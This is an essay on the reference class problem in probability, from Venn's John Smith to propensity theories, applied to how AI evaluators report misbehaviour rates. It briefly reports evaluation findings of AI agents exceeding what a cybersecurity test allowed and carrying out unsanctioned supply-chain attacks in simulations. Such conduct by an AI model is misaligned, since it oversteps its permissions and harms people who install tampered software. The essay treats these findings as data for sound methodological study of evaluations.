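# The reference class problem and whether an AI model has a tendency to misbehave independent of context

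## What is the reference class problem?

The reference class problem is a difficulty in probability theory. Any single event belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one class may be rare in another, so the event's probability seems to depend on which class is used. John Venn, an English logician, described the problem in the nineteenth century, and philosophers and statisticians still argue over it. It arises wherever people use figures about a group to judge one case, as insurers do when they price a policy, doctors when they give a prognosis, and parole boards when they consider a release. It now also arises for the companies and institutes that test AI models and publish how often a model misbehaved.

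### One man, two survival rates

Venn used the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old man, and asked how likely he is to live to sixty-one. If we know only his age and sex, and 80% of fifty-year-old men live that long, then 80% seems a sensible answer. But Smith is also English and has tuberculosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live to sixty-one, but only 30% of fifty-year-old men with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both classes and both figures rest on good records, so it is unclear whether his chance is 80% or 30%.

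The natural reply is to look up consumptive Englishmen. If the records exist, that is a good reply, though Smith also has a trade, a diet and a family history, and the same conflict can break out again one level down. If the records do not exist, the two figures already in hand cannot stand in for them. Imagine 10,000 Englishmen aged fifty and 1,000 consumptive men aged fifty from all countries, with 200 men in both groups. Here are two ways things could have gone:

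| Men who live to sixty-one | If all 200 consumptive Englishmen live | If none of the 200 lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other Englishmen (9,800) | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Other consumptive men (800) | 100 | 300 |
| All Englishmen (10,000) | 8,000 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| All consumptive men (1,000) | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |

Only the bottom two rows have been recorded, and they are the same in both columns. So the records are consistent with every man like Smith surviving, or with every one of them dying.

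Venn illustrated the problem with a medical example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten consumptives, and a doctor must decide whether to send Smith, a consumptive Englishman, there. Venn granted that most people would go by Smith's consumption and ignore his nationality. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on medical knowledge that the two figures don't contain.

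Generalisations about every member of a class don't cause this problem. If no man with a certain cancer lives five years, then a man with that cancer will not live twenty, whatever else is true of him. Two such generalisations, if both are true, never lead to opposite conclusions about a man who belongs to both classes. But one true percentage can make Smith's survival look likely while another makes it look unlikely, even though the two don't strictly contradict each other, since each is about a group.

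The problem is milder when the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within men and men within animals. The percentages still differ, but the classes can be ordered from broad to narrow, and most people are inclined to use the narrowest one for which good figures exist. The classes of Englishmen and consumptives can't be ordered this way because they overlap and neither is narrower than the other. Venn called this the aggravated form of the problem.

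An insurance office could charge Smith the rate for Englishmen or the rate for consumptives, and either way its books would balance over many customers, provided that the mix of customers stayed the same. Venn saw that the mix would soon change, because consumptive Englishmen would find out which rate was cheaper. He concluded from this that the 80% was only an average over men who share some of Smith's circumstances. Someone who complains that Smith now has two different chances of survival is asking for a number that is right for Smith individually, which statistics cannot supply.

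### The general form

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that obeys rules the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov laid down in 1933: no probability is negative, the whole range of possible outcomes has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules let us calculate some probabilities from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that they hardly constrain the numbers we start with, so they don't determine whether Smith's probability is 80% or 30%.

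A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability that a fair die lands on 1, given that it lands on an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. A relative frequency is the number of members of a class that have some attribute, divided by the total number of members. The class in the denominator is the reference class. For frequencies, the ratio formula only requires counting. For example, the share of Englishmen who reach sixty-one is the number of Englishmen who reach sixty-one divided by the number of Englishmen.

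Let E be a single event, such as Smith's reaching sixty-one or failing to. E belongs to both S1 and S2, but its probability of turning out a certain way is p1 as a member of S1 and a different number, p2, as a member of S2. Neither class stands out as the correct one. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, described this ambiguity in 1949 and recorded the name it still has, "the problem of the reference class".

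People usually want a single-case probability, the probability of one particular event, such as this man's death, tomorrow's rain, or the next launch of this rocket. Frequencies fit single cases badly. A coin tossed exactly once lands heads in either 0% or 100% of its tosses, whether or not it is fair. A frequentist, who holds that probabilities are frequencies, therefore has to group the event with others and choose which others to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's chance of living to eighty. He has one chance as a male, another as a non-smoker, and another as a male non-smoker, and a frequentist can't give him a chance that doesn't depend on such a grouping. Richard von Mises, who built the best-known mathematical version of the frequency theory, accepted this and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no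 meaning at all for us".

That is consistent, but it gives up a lot. A patient who asks about her chances is asking about herself, and she would not be satisfied to hear that the question is meaningless. A frequentist also can't substitute the proportion in just any class. The encyclopedia's author, the philosopher Alan Hájek, notes that he belongs to a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a certain sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Half of these are under seven feet tall, but nobody would say that his probability of being under seven feet tall is therefore one half. A frequentist who wants to exclude mere tallies like this one needs an account of what makes a class a proper one.

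### Two problems under one name

Hájek has argued that two problems go by this name and that they need separate treatment.

The *metaphysical* problem is whether an event has a probability of its own or only a probability relative to each class it belongs to (S1, S2, and so on). If there is a single true probability for Smith, something in the world must make it the true one, perhaps the condition of his body or his whole physical situation. If there isn't, then "the probability that Smith reaches sixty-one" is incomplete, like "the distance to London" without a starting point.

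The *epistemological* problem is which class's probability should guide what we believe and do. Smith's insurer has to set a premium, and Smith has to decide whether to buy an annuity. Neither can act on a list of probabilities, one for each class.

Solving either the metaphysical or the epistemological problem need not solve the other. Suppose Smith has a true probability of survival, fixed by the exact state of his lungs. His insurer cannot examine his lungs in that much detail, so it still has to choose a table. Or suppose all probabilities are relative to a class and no class is privileged. The insurer may still have excellent reason to prefer one table to another, because it will lose less money by using it. Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if we treat conditional probability as basic, but that the epistemological problem remains. Whether he is right about the metaphysical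 problem matters a good deal for what we can say about an AI model.

### From John Smith to a language model

A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Given a text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text, typically a word or part of a word. It picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This random choice is called *sampling*, and engineers can adjust how strongly it favours the likeliest pieces. Because of sampling, the same model can give different replies to the same text. When the model works as an agent, some of the text it produces consists of commands to other software, and the results are added to the text before the calculation continues. A *run* is one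 such process from beginning to end.

A model's weights stay the same from one run to the next, so any change in its behaviour comes from chance or from the *context*. Context means everything else outside the weights that affects what the model does in a run: its instructions, the conversation so far, the tools it can use, the environment it works in and the sampling settings.

Evaluators distinguish how often a model misbehaves from what it is able to do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that capability evaluations test what models can do, while alignment evaluations have to establish whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity. It considers the second a much harder scientific problem. AI researchers often call what alignment evaluations look for a "propensity", but philosophers of probability were already using that word for a physical disposition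 of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. Some of them explain probability as this kind of disposition. In what follows, *propensity* has only the philosophers' meaning, and *tendency* means how an AI model is inclined to behave.

A test of tendency produces a *misbehaviour rate*, which is the share of runs, in a stated set of contexts, in which the model does what the evaluator has defined as misbehaviour. This rate is a relative frequency, and its reference class is the runs in those contexts. "This model misbehaved in x% of runs" therefore has the same form as "30% of consumptive men aged fifty live to sixty-one". Both sentences give a proportion within a class, which readers may be tempted to apply to something that is not a class, such as Smith, the model's next run or the model itself.

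An incident at AISI shows how much the estimated rate of misbehavior depends on the reference class. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents took actions that went beyond what the test allowed. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found such actions in 10 of them, or 8%. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one of the 10 bad runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest of the actions came from Mythos 5. If each run used a single model, the rate was 9 in 43 for Mythos 5, or about 21%, and 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%. A given run of Mythos 5 therefore belongs to one class with a rate of 8% and another with a rate of 21%. Most people would readily choose the second class, since it is narrower and the choice of model plainly matters. But all 43 runs were cybersecurity tests, and a person who uses Mythos 5 to tidy a spreadsheet has no obvious reason to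 adopt 21% as the chance that it will overstep.

Evaluators sometimes choose a reference class because it is untypical. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, OpenAI reports results on conversations it selected because its existing models were not yet handling them well, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Testing on hard conversations is a sound way to find faults, but it means that the same weights have one error rate on those conversations and another in everyday use, and both rates are correct.

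Even the ranking of two models by how much they misbehave can depend on the reference class. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later the same month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than previous OpenAI models did. The two teams counted different kinds of misbehaviour in different contexts, so their results do not conflict. Someone who asks which model is more inclined to misbehave, without specifying a context or a kind of misbehaviour, has the same problem as Smith's doctor with the two sets of figures about Madeira.

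Smith will either reach sixty-one or not, and this happens only once, but an evaluator can run a model on exactly the same text a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves. So a model may well have a definite probability of misbehaving in one exactly specified context, even if Smith has no definite probability of survival. It may also have a tendency to misbehave that stays the same when the context changes, or every probability of misbehaving may depend on both the model and a set of contexts. People talk as if models have such a constant tendency when they call one honest and another deceptive without adding "in these contexts", much as they call one glass fragile and another tough.

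## Can a rule pick out the right class?

People who work with statistics every day seldom struggle to choose a class, which suggests that they follow some rule, and philosophers have tried to state it. In 1949 Reichenbach gave the best-known version, which is to base the probability of a single event on the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. A doctor with good records for fifty-year-old men, and equally good records for those with tuberculosis, should use the second set. Reichenbach called the resulting number a posit, and did not think it was John Smith's own probability. A posit is something we treat as true so that we can act on it, as a gambler does in placing a bet.

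### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The rule makes sense because each fact we add about a person may be relevant to what will happen to him. But each added fact also shrinks the class. If 700 of 1,000 men survived, the 70% survival rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.4 percentage points. If 10 of 20 men survived, the standard error of the 50% rate is about 11 points.

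Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects that "reliable" is vague. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, answers part of this objection. He notes that we can calculate how unreliable a small class is, and so measure what we lose by narrowing the class. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. This calculation doesn't settle how much error to accept in return for a closer match. An insurer with thousands of policies and a patient considering one operation could accept different amounts of error, and they would then get different probabilities for the same man.

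Franklin also corrects the rule by saying that we should narrow a class only by attributes relevant to the outcome. If we divide Englishmen by the weekday they were born on, we get narrower classes and worse estimates. And if we keep adding facts about Smith, relevant or not, we end up with a class that contains only Smith, whose outcome we don't yet know. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence in law, argues that a class with a single member has lost the general character that made reference classes scientific.

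Hájek's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that when classes overlap, as Englishmen and consumptives do, there may be no narrowest class with good statistics. In Venn's island example, with new figures, 70% of 1,000 English visitors to Madeira survive, and 20% of 100 consumptive visitors survive. Twenty people belong to both groups, and nobody has recorded their survival separately.

As with Smith's survival to sixty-one, the totals are compatible with all of the twenty surviving or none, and here also with any number in between. If k of the twenty survive, then so do 700 − k of the other 980 English visitors and 20 − k of the other 80 consumptives, and both numbers are possible for every k from 0 to 20. The survival rate among the twenty could therefore be any multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%. Averaging 70% and 20% gives 45%, but the records support that figure no more than they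 support 5% or 95%.

Totals like these do sometimes narrow the range. If 60 of the 100 consumptives had been English, then at most 20 of those 60 could have survived, so their rate could not have been above a third. In rare cases the totals settle the question. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a rodeo with 1,000 people in the stands, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are Boy Scouts, and nine of these paid. Three are Canadians, and two of these paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we class him with the whole crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians, and the paper presents the case as one with no data on Canadian Boy Scouts. But nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid. Someone must have been counted twice, and Alfred is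 the only person in both groups, so he certainly paid.

Usually no such trick is available. Reichenbach himself accepted that when two overlapping classes give conflicting probabilities and we know nothing about the overlap, no formal method gives an answer, and we have to collect more data. Franklin came to the same view sixty years later. He considers a man who is both a Texan and a philosopher, in a world where 99% of Texans but 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and calls the problem "unsolved".

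### When two classes conflict

Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher, spent several decades on rules for such conflicts. A sample gives only a rough idea of a frequency, so he treated what we know about a class as a range, such as "between 69% and 71%". For him, two ranges conflict when neither lies inside the other. The version he published with Choh Man Teng in 2001 has roughly three main steps. If two classes conflict and one lies inside the other, we drop the broader class. If the remaining ranges don't conflict, we use the narrowest. If some still conflict, we use the narrowest range that covers them all.

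Kyburg's rule improves on Reichenbach's where there are few records. Suppose that between 69% and 71% of Englishmen survive, and that the few records of English clockmakers show only that between 50% and 90% of them do. The first range lies inside the second, so the two don't conflict, and an English clockmaker gets the more precise figure. If the clockmakers' range were 20% to 40%, it would conflict with the figure for Englishmen and replace it. Kyburg therefore doesn't need to decide separately whether the clockmakers' statistics are reliable enough to use. But he still has to choose how confident to be that the true frequency lies in the range, and this brings back some of the vagueness, because a higher level of confidence means wider ranges and fewer conflicts.

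For an English consumptive in Madeira, the rules give a range of 20% to 70% for the probability of survival. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, but the survival rate among the twenty could just as well be 0% or 100%, both outside that range. Kyburg could reply that the range describes how strongly to believe that one man will survive, which needn't match the unknown rate in the man's group. Even so, it is hard to see why someone who knows that the rate could be anything should rule out a 10% degree of belief.

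The rules also need a list of the classes that may compete. Smith belongs to a class made up of himself and 999 men known to have reached sixty-one, in which at least 99.9% reach that age, and to another made up of himself and 999 men who died at sixty, in which almost nobody does. If both classes count, the shortest range that covers everything runs from nearly 0% to 100% and is useless. Kyburg kept out such artificial classes by restricting which descriptions could define a class. That is reasonable, but it means much of the choice comes before the rules apply.

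### Classes with no relevant divisions left

Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, instead advised using the broadest homogeneous class to which the case belongs. A class is homogeneous with respect to an outcome if every further division leaves the outcome equally common in each part. Choosing the broadest such class prevents irrelevant facts, such as the day of Smith's birth, from narrowing it.

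Homogeneity explains what the doctor's medical knowledge adds in Venn's example. If consumptives do equally well in Madeira whatever their nationality, the doctor is right to ignore that Smith is English once we know he has tuberculosis. If English consumptives do better or worse than others, neither of the two classes on record is homogeneous, so neither figure is right for Smith.

Any group of men can be divided into those who will reach sixty-one and those who won't, with survival rates of 100% and 0%. If that division counted as relevant, no class with a rate between the two would be homogeneous. So Salmon allowed only divisions that we could make without using the outcome. But the same problem returns if the state of Smith's body and surroundings at fifty already determines whether he will reach sixty-one. Dividing by that state is allowed, and every homogeneous class again has a rate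 of 0% or 100%. In such a world, 80% is never the right probability for anyone, even if it is useful to an insurer.

Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody with finite data and computing power can find a homogeneous class, or verify that they have found one, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the class. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, an earlier paper by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), gives an example. If it rains on half of all days, every day might have a 50% chance of rain. Or God might have picked half the days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. No record of wet and dry days could distinguish these two worlds, even though the class of all days is homogeneous in the first and a mixture of days with a 0% and a 100% chance of rain in the second.

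In practice, people act on classes that nobody believes are homogeneous. British guidance on high blood pressure in 2011 recommended one kind of drug as the first treatment for patients under 55, and another kind for older patients and for black patients of African or Caribbean family origin "of any age". A forty-year-old black patient of Caribbean origin belongs to two classes with different recommendations, and the words "of any age" mean that the second recommendation applies. This rule reflects a judgement that family origin matters more than age for such a patient, which doesn't require all black patients to respond alike.

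### Refusing to give single cases a probability

Von Mises refused to speak of one person's probability of death. He held that only a *collective* has probabilities. A collective is an endless sequence of similar events, such as tosses of one coin, that meets two conditions. The relative frequency of each outcome must settle towards a fixed limit, and it must settle towards the same limit in any subsequence that we pick out without looking at the outcomes. (Salmon borrowed from this second condition when he excluded divisions based on the outcome.) On this view, the 70% and 20% figures for Madeira describe two different collectives rather than Smith himself.

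Von Mises's theory doesn't specify which collective Smith's insurer should use. It also fits only some of what statisticians do. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a statistical model of the world's weather that includes a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020. That moment occurs only once and belongs to no natural sequence of similar moments. Statisticians often build models like this, and if von Mises was right, it is unclear what many of the numbers in them mean.

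### Choosing a class in court

Courts have to decide cases even if probabilities of single events are meaningless. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill at least doubled her risk. She wants the court to think her risk before the spill was low, so she proposes comparing herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes and proposes comparing her with smokers. Neither side will propose a silly class, such as women who like sushi and own blue handbags, because the jury would see through it. The jury therefore has to choose between two plausible classes, and Cheng thinks its intuitions are of little help.

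Cheng proposes treating the choice of reference class as what statisticians call model selection. A more complicated formula can make a curve pass closer to a scatter of points, but past a certain stage the curve follows accidents in the data and predicts new points worse. A very narrow reference class has the same fault, while a very broad one is like a curve that is too simple. Statisticians have criteria for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng wants courts to use them to choose reference classes.

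One such criterion, which Franklin names in his discussion of Cheng, is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, L is the probability of the observed data under the model with the best-fitting values of those quantities, and ln is the natural logarithm. The model with the lowest score is best. A better fit lowers the score, and each additional quantity raises it by 2.

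Suppose that 60 of 200 women who lived far from the spill developed an illness anyway. The figures are invented, and each division in the table splits the women into two groups of 100.

| How we divide the 200 women | Share who became ill | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No division | 30% | 246.3 |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 40% and 20% | 238.7 |
| Born January to June and born July to December | 31% and 29% | 248.3 |

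Dividing the women by smoking, unlike dividing them by birthday, improves the fit enough to justify the extra quantity. So a smoker's risk without the spill was 40%, and if her risk after it was 66%, it did not double. If the court had used the figure for all 200 women, it would have found that her risk more than doubled, and she might have won.

Cheng supports his proposal with cases including *United States v. Shonubi*. In December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Nigeria with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The heroin weighed 427.4 grams. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips, and under federal sentencing guidelines the heroin from those trips counted as well, although nobody had seen or weighed it. Weinstein at first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to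 estimate a total of about 3.4 kilograms, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The guideline range for the heroin from the last trip alone was 78 to 97 months.

An appeals court rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence" of what Shonubi had carried before. Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other Nigerian couriers who had swallowed heroin and been caught at the same airport in the same period. They had carried 432.1 grams on average. The government's expert ran 100,000 computer simulations, each adding up seven of these weights drawn at random. He concluded that there was a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2.7 kilograms on his seven earlier trips. Two of the experts' other estimates, which assumed that couriers start with small loads and learn to swallow more, put the total for all eight trips at about 1.9 and 1.5 kilograms. Weinstein settled on between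 one and three kilograms and again sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

The appeals court threw this out too. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, wrote for the court that the records showed what 117 other people had done, and nothing specific about Shonubi. He allowed that they arguably gave some basis for an estimate. His main concern was that the guidelines punished a defendant for conduct no jury had considered, and as severely as for conduct he had been convicted of. He wanted stronger evidence before a judge used that power. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that a requirement of this kind rests on moral and political values, such as respect for personal autonomy, and has no scientific basis. That seems to describe the decision correctly, since the court never held that some other class would have given a better estimate. The last resentencing in *United States v. Shonubi* counted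 the 427.4 grams, added a penalty for perjury, and resulted in a sentence of 97 months.

Cheng's method would not have solved Weinstein's problem, because it needs data that he did not have. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and Franklin asks why the court should compare him with Nigerian drug couriers and not with other toll collectors. The answer is obvious, but only from general knowledge, since nobody had collected statistics on how much heroin toll collectors carry through airports. A more serious problem is that customs officers had caught all 117 couriers in the class. If couriers with heavier loads are easier to catch, the average load of caught couriers is too high an estimate for trips on which nobody was caught, including Shonubi's first seven. No criterion for comparing models can correct for this when the data contain no successful trips.

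Cheng writes that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, so his method can only compare the classes that the two sides put forward. He acknowledges this as the main limit of his proposal, but thinks such a comparison is enough for a court, whose job is to decide between two parties. Franklin replies that someone must still judge which attributes are worth considering, and that experts and cross-examination are better suited to testing that judgement than a formula is. He adds that the Akaike criterion is only one of several respectable options and that its theoretical basis is open to dispute. Outside a courtroom, no opposing lawyers limit the choice to two classes, so anyone who uses the method has to draw up the list of candidates alone.

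### Many predictions at once

All these rules are attempts to get from facts about groups to a probability for an individual. The statistician Philip Dawid calls this group-to-individual reasoning, and he doubts that anyone can do it in an entirely satisfactory way. He also considers the opposite direction, which starts by supposing that each person has an "individual risk", such as the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie. We can't check one such number against one outcome, but we can check many of them together. A doctor's forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk fall ill.

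Calibration in one group is a weak test, because a person belongs to many groups. A forecaster's risk estimates for visitors to Madeira could be right on average for the English and right on average for consumptives, and still be badly wrong for English consumptives. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes a similar claim by defenders of the risk scores that courts and lenders use, that a score calibrated within each group means the same thing for members of every group. Hu argues that calibration within a few chosen groups does not guarantee this, because actual people belong to many groups at once.

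Dawid finds that if we require calibration in every group we could pick out using a given body of information, the individual risks become essentially unique. But they are unique only relative to that information, and typically nobody can compute them. With finite data, computer scientists can calibrate a model on a long list of groups, a technique called *multicalibration*. Two models calibrated on all of these groups may still give Smith very different chances.

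Aaron Roth, a computer scientist, and Alexander Tolbert, a philosopher, separate the reference class problem for one individual from the problem "at scale", where someone uses a statistical model to make predictions about thousands of people. They argue that the problem is milder at scale, even though every prediction depends on a debatable choice of class. If two models give different predictions for many people, we can use those differences to show that at least one of the models is wrong.

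Suppose a hospital has two models, A and B, that predict how likely patients are to need to come back after they go home. For a certain group of patients, A's predictions average 0.6 and B's average 0.3. Whatever share of the group comes back, at least one of these averages will be off by 0.15 or more, because they are 0.3 apart. The hospital can find out which one by counting how many of the patients return.

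The procedure, which Roth and Tolbert developed with Weinstein, repeats this step. In outline, with a tolerance ε (say 0.05), it runs as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε.
2. Separate the people for whom A's prediction is higher from those for whom B's is higher, and keep the larger group.
3. Measure how often the outcome occurs in that group.
4. Take the model whose average prediction is further from this figure, and shift all its predictions for the group up or down by the amount of its average error.
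5. Repeat until the predictions differ by more than ε for less than a share ε of the population.

The correction in step 4 always makes the model more accurate. Let x be the model's error for one person, which is its prediction minus the outcome (1 if the patient comes back, 0 if not), and let d be the average of x over the group. After the shift, each error is x − d. The average of (x − d)² equals the average of x² minus d², so the model's average squared error in the group falls by exactly d². If the hospital's patients return at a rate of 0.4, then A is wrong by 0.2 on average, and the correction lowers its squared error in the group by 0.04. If the group contains a tenth of all patients, A's squared error over the whole population falls by 0.004. (The shift may push a few predictions below 0 or above 1, but moving these back to 0 or 1 only reduces the error further.)

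The procedure has to stop because each correction lowers one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero. As long as the procedure continues, the two models disagree about at least a share ε of the population, so the larger group in step 2 contains at least ε/2 of it. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one is wrong by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by more than ε/2 × (ε/2)², or ε³/8. If the models begin with squared errors E₁ and E₂, there can be at most 8(E₁ + E₂)/ε³ corrections. With both errors at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, the limit is 12,800, which a computer can handle easily.

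This calculation assumes that the hospital knows the true rate in each group, but in practice it has to estimate the rates from a sample. The sample needn't be enormous. Roth and Tolbert put it at around 34,000 records for a tolerance of 0.05, and its size doesn't depend on how much information the models use about each patient.

The result answers part of the objection to Cheng. Nobody has to think of the decisive reference class in advance, because it comes from the disagreement, and it may be an unnamed group that no lawyer would have proposed. Anyone who has two equally accurate models that disagree about a large share of the population can also use them to make a better one, so no one has to accept both. Researchers still often train equally accurate models that disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein explain that this happens because researchers consider only models of a certain form,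 such as decision trees of limited depth, and the corrected model might not have that form.

But the procedure guarantees that forecasts agree, not that they are true. Two forecasters who both give every day a 50% chance of rain agree even if God settled each day's weather in advance. If a third forecaster predicts better, they will have to change their numbers, but they can't tell from their agreement whether such a forecaster is possible. The guarantee also covers only the population the sample came from. A hospital that reconciles its models on last year's patients has no assurance that they will agree about a new kind of patient.

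Even after two models are reconciled, they may still give different predictions for a few people. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein imagine a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of the population for whom this happens. The paper suggests that, because such people are few, a panel of experts could look at each case, or the institution could use whichever prediction is more favourable to him. Either might be a fair way to treat Kasey, but neither would tell him his probability. If the models later give the same prediction for him, it will be because someone corrected them for a large group to which he belongs. He could still ask whether that was the right group for him, just as Smith could ask about Englishmen and consumptives.

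## Does a physical propensity give a single event its own probability?

The rules for choosing a reference class use facts about a group to estimate an individual's probability. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, proposed in articles of 1957 and 1959 that we start instead from the physical conditions that produce an event. Salt has a propensity to dissolve in water even if nobody ever puts it there. Popper thought that a die, together with the way we throw it, has a propensity of the same general kind to land on six, and that the strength of this propensity is the probability of a six. If Popper was right, John Smith may have a probability of reaching sixty-one that comes from his body and surroundings and doesn't depend on any mortality table.

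### Popper's two dice

Popper had been a frequentist since the 1930s, and he changed his mind partly because of quantum physics. When physicists send electrons one at a time through a barrier with two slits, the electrons build up a striped pattern on the screen behind it. Closing one slit changes the pattern, and so where each electron is likely to land. Popper concluded that the probabilities belong to the whole experimental arrangement, and that they are physically real even for a single electron.

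Popper was also dissatisfied with what frequentists could say about single events, and his 1959 paper explains why with an example of two dice. One die is loaded, and long experience has shown that it lands on six about one time in four. The other is fair. Someone makes a very long series of throws with the loaded die, but uses the fair die for two or three of them. Popper thought the probability of a six on each of those few throws was clearly 1/6. Yet they belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, and two or three throws are too few to change that frequency noticeably. The frequency among the fair throws alone can't be 1/6 either, since three throws can only produce sixes at a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

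A frequentist can reply that the fair throws belong to a different series, the long run of fair throws that someone could make. Popper accepted this reply but thought it gave up the frequency theory. Nobody has made those throws, and we know which imaginary series to use only because we know which die was thrown. The frequentist now has to require that the same conditions produce every throw in the series. Popper thought it was then easy to conclude that the probability belongs to those conditions, even if we throw the die only once.

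Von Mises would have rejected the first step of Popper's argument, because he denied that a single throw has a probability. Popper's example can therefore persuade only people who already think the fair throw has a probability of 1/6. Most people do, including anyone who has to bet on it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", something like a person's habit. Popper attributed the propensity to the arrangement instead, because the same die can behave differently in different conditions. A loaded die would probably show less bias on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. A coin tossed onto a table with slots cut into it can land on its edge, which it almost never does on a flat table. So the loaded die's probability of 1/4 depends on the die, the throw, the table and gravity.

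### Conditions that we can repeat

Popper's idea leaves open how much of the world counts as part of the arrangement, and his successors disagreed about it. Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, divides their theories into long-run and single-case theories and defends a long-run one. On that theory, a propensity belongs to a set of repeatable conditions. A propensity of 1/4 to produce a six means that the conditions would produce sixes about a quarter of the time if we repeated them often.

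This excludes some of the classes that trouble a frequentist. For example, Hájek describes a class made up of himself, two landmarks and a sandcastle. No repeatable process produces the members of this class, so there is no propensity to produce short ones.

But we can't repeat conditions without deciding what counts as doing the same thing again, so the reference class problem returns. In 2023, a team led by the psychologist František Bartoš found that, in 350,757 tosses, coins landed the same way up as they started about 50.8% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin that starts heads up is therefore repeating "toss a coin", which produces heads half the time, and also "toss a coin that starts heads up", which produces heads slightly more often. If we also specified the speed and spin closely enough, the coin would land the same way nearly every time, as the statistician Persi Diaconis showed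 with a coin-tossing machine. All these descriptions are true of the same toss, and each gives it a different propensity.

For Smith the differences are much larger. "Being a fifty-year-old Englishman" and "being a fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis" are both repeatable conditions, and Smith meets both. Gillies accepts that objective probabilities belong to repeatable conditions, and that a probability for a single event is in general a degree of belief. Knowledge of propensities can guide that belief, but reasonable people may disagree about which conditions to use. Gillies's theory therefore explains why throws of a fair die can be grouped together, but it does not give Smith a probability of his own.

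Long-run theories also have trouble linking propensities to frequencies. *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* objects that a propensity doesn't guarantee any frequency, because a fair die can produce any sequence of results. For example, the probability of throwing one 100 times without a six is (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 80 million. So we can say only that a die with a propensity of 1/6 to land on six would *very probably* do so about a sixth of the time. If we then explain "very probably" as a strong propensity, our explanation of propensity is circular.

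Gillies adopts a rule for testing propensity claims instead of looking for a definition, much as statisticians do. Suppose someone claims that a die has a propensity of 1/4 to land on six. In 1,000 throws we would expect about 250 sixes, with a standard deviation of about 14. If only 167 appear, which is about six standard deviations too few, we treat the claim as refuted, even though this result would still be possible if the claim were true. This is a sensible way to connect propensities with evidence, but it works only where we can repeat the conditions, which is one reason Gillies restricts propensities to repeatable conditions.

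### A single trial

Ronald Giere, an American philosopher, defended a single-case theory in 1973, in which a propensity belongs to a chance set-up on a particular trial. Popper's fair die has a propensity of 1/6 to land on six on this throw, even if the die is destroyed immediately afterwards. Giere doesn't define propensities by long-run frequencies, but they can be used to calculate how likely those frequencies are. If each of 1,000 independent throws of a loaded die has a propensity of 1/4 to produce a six, the propensity for the total number of sixes to fall between 200 and 300 is more than 99.9%.

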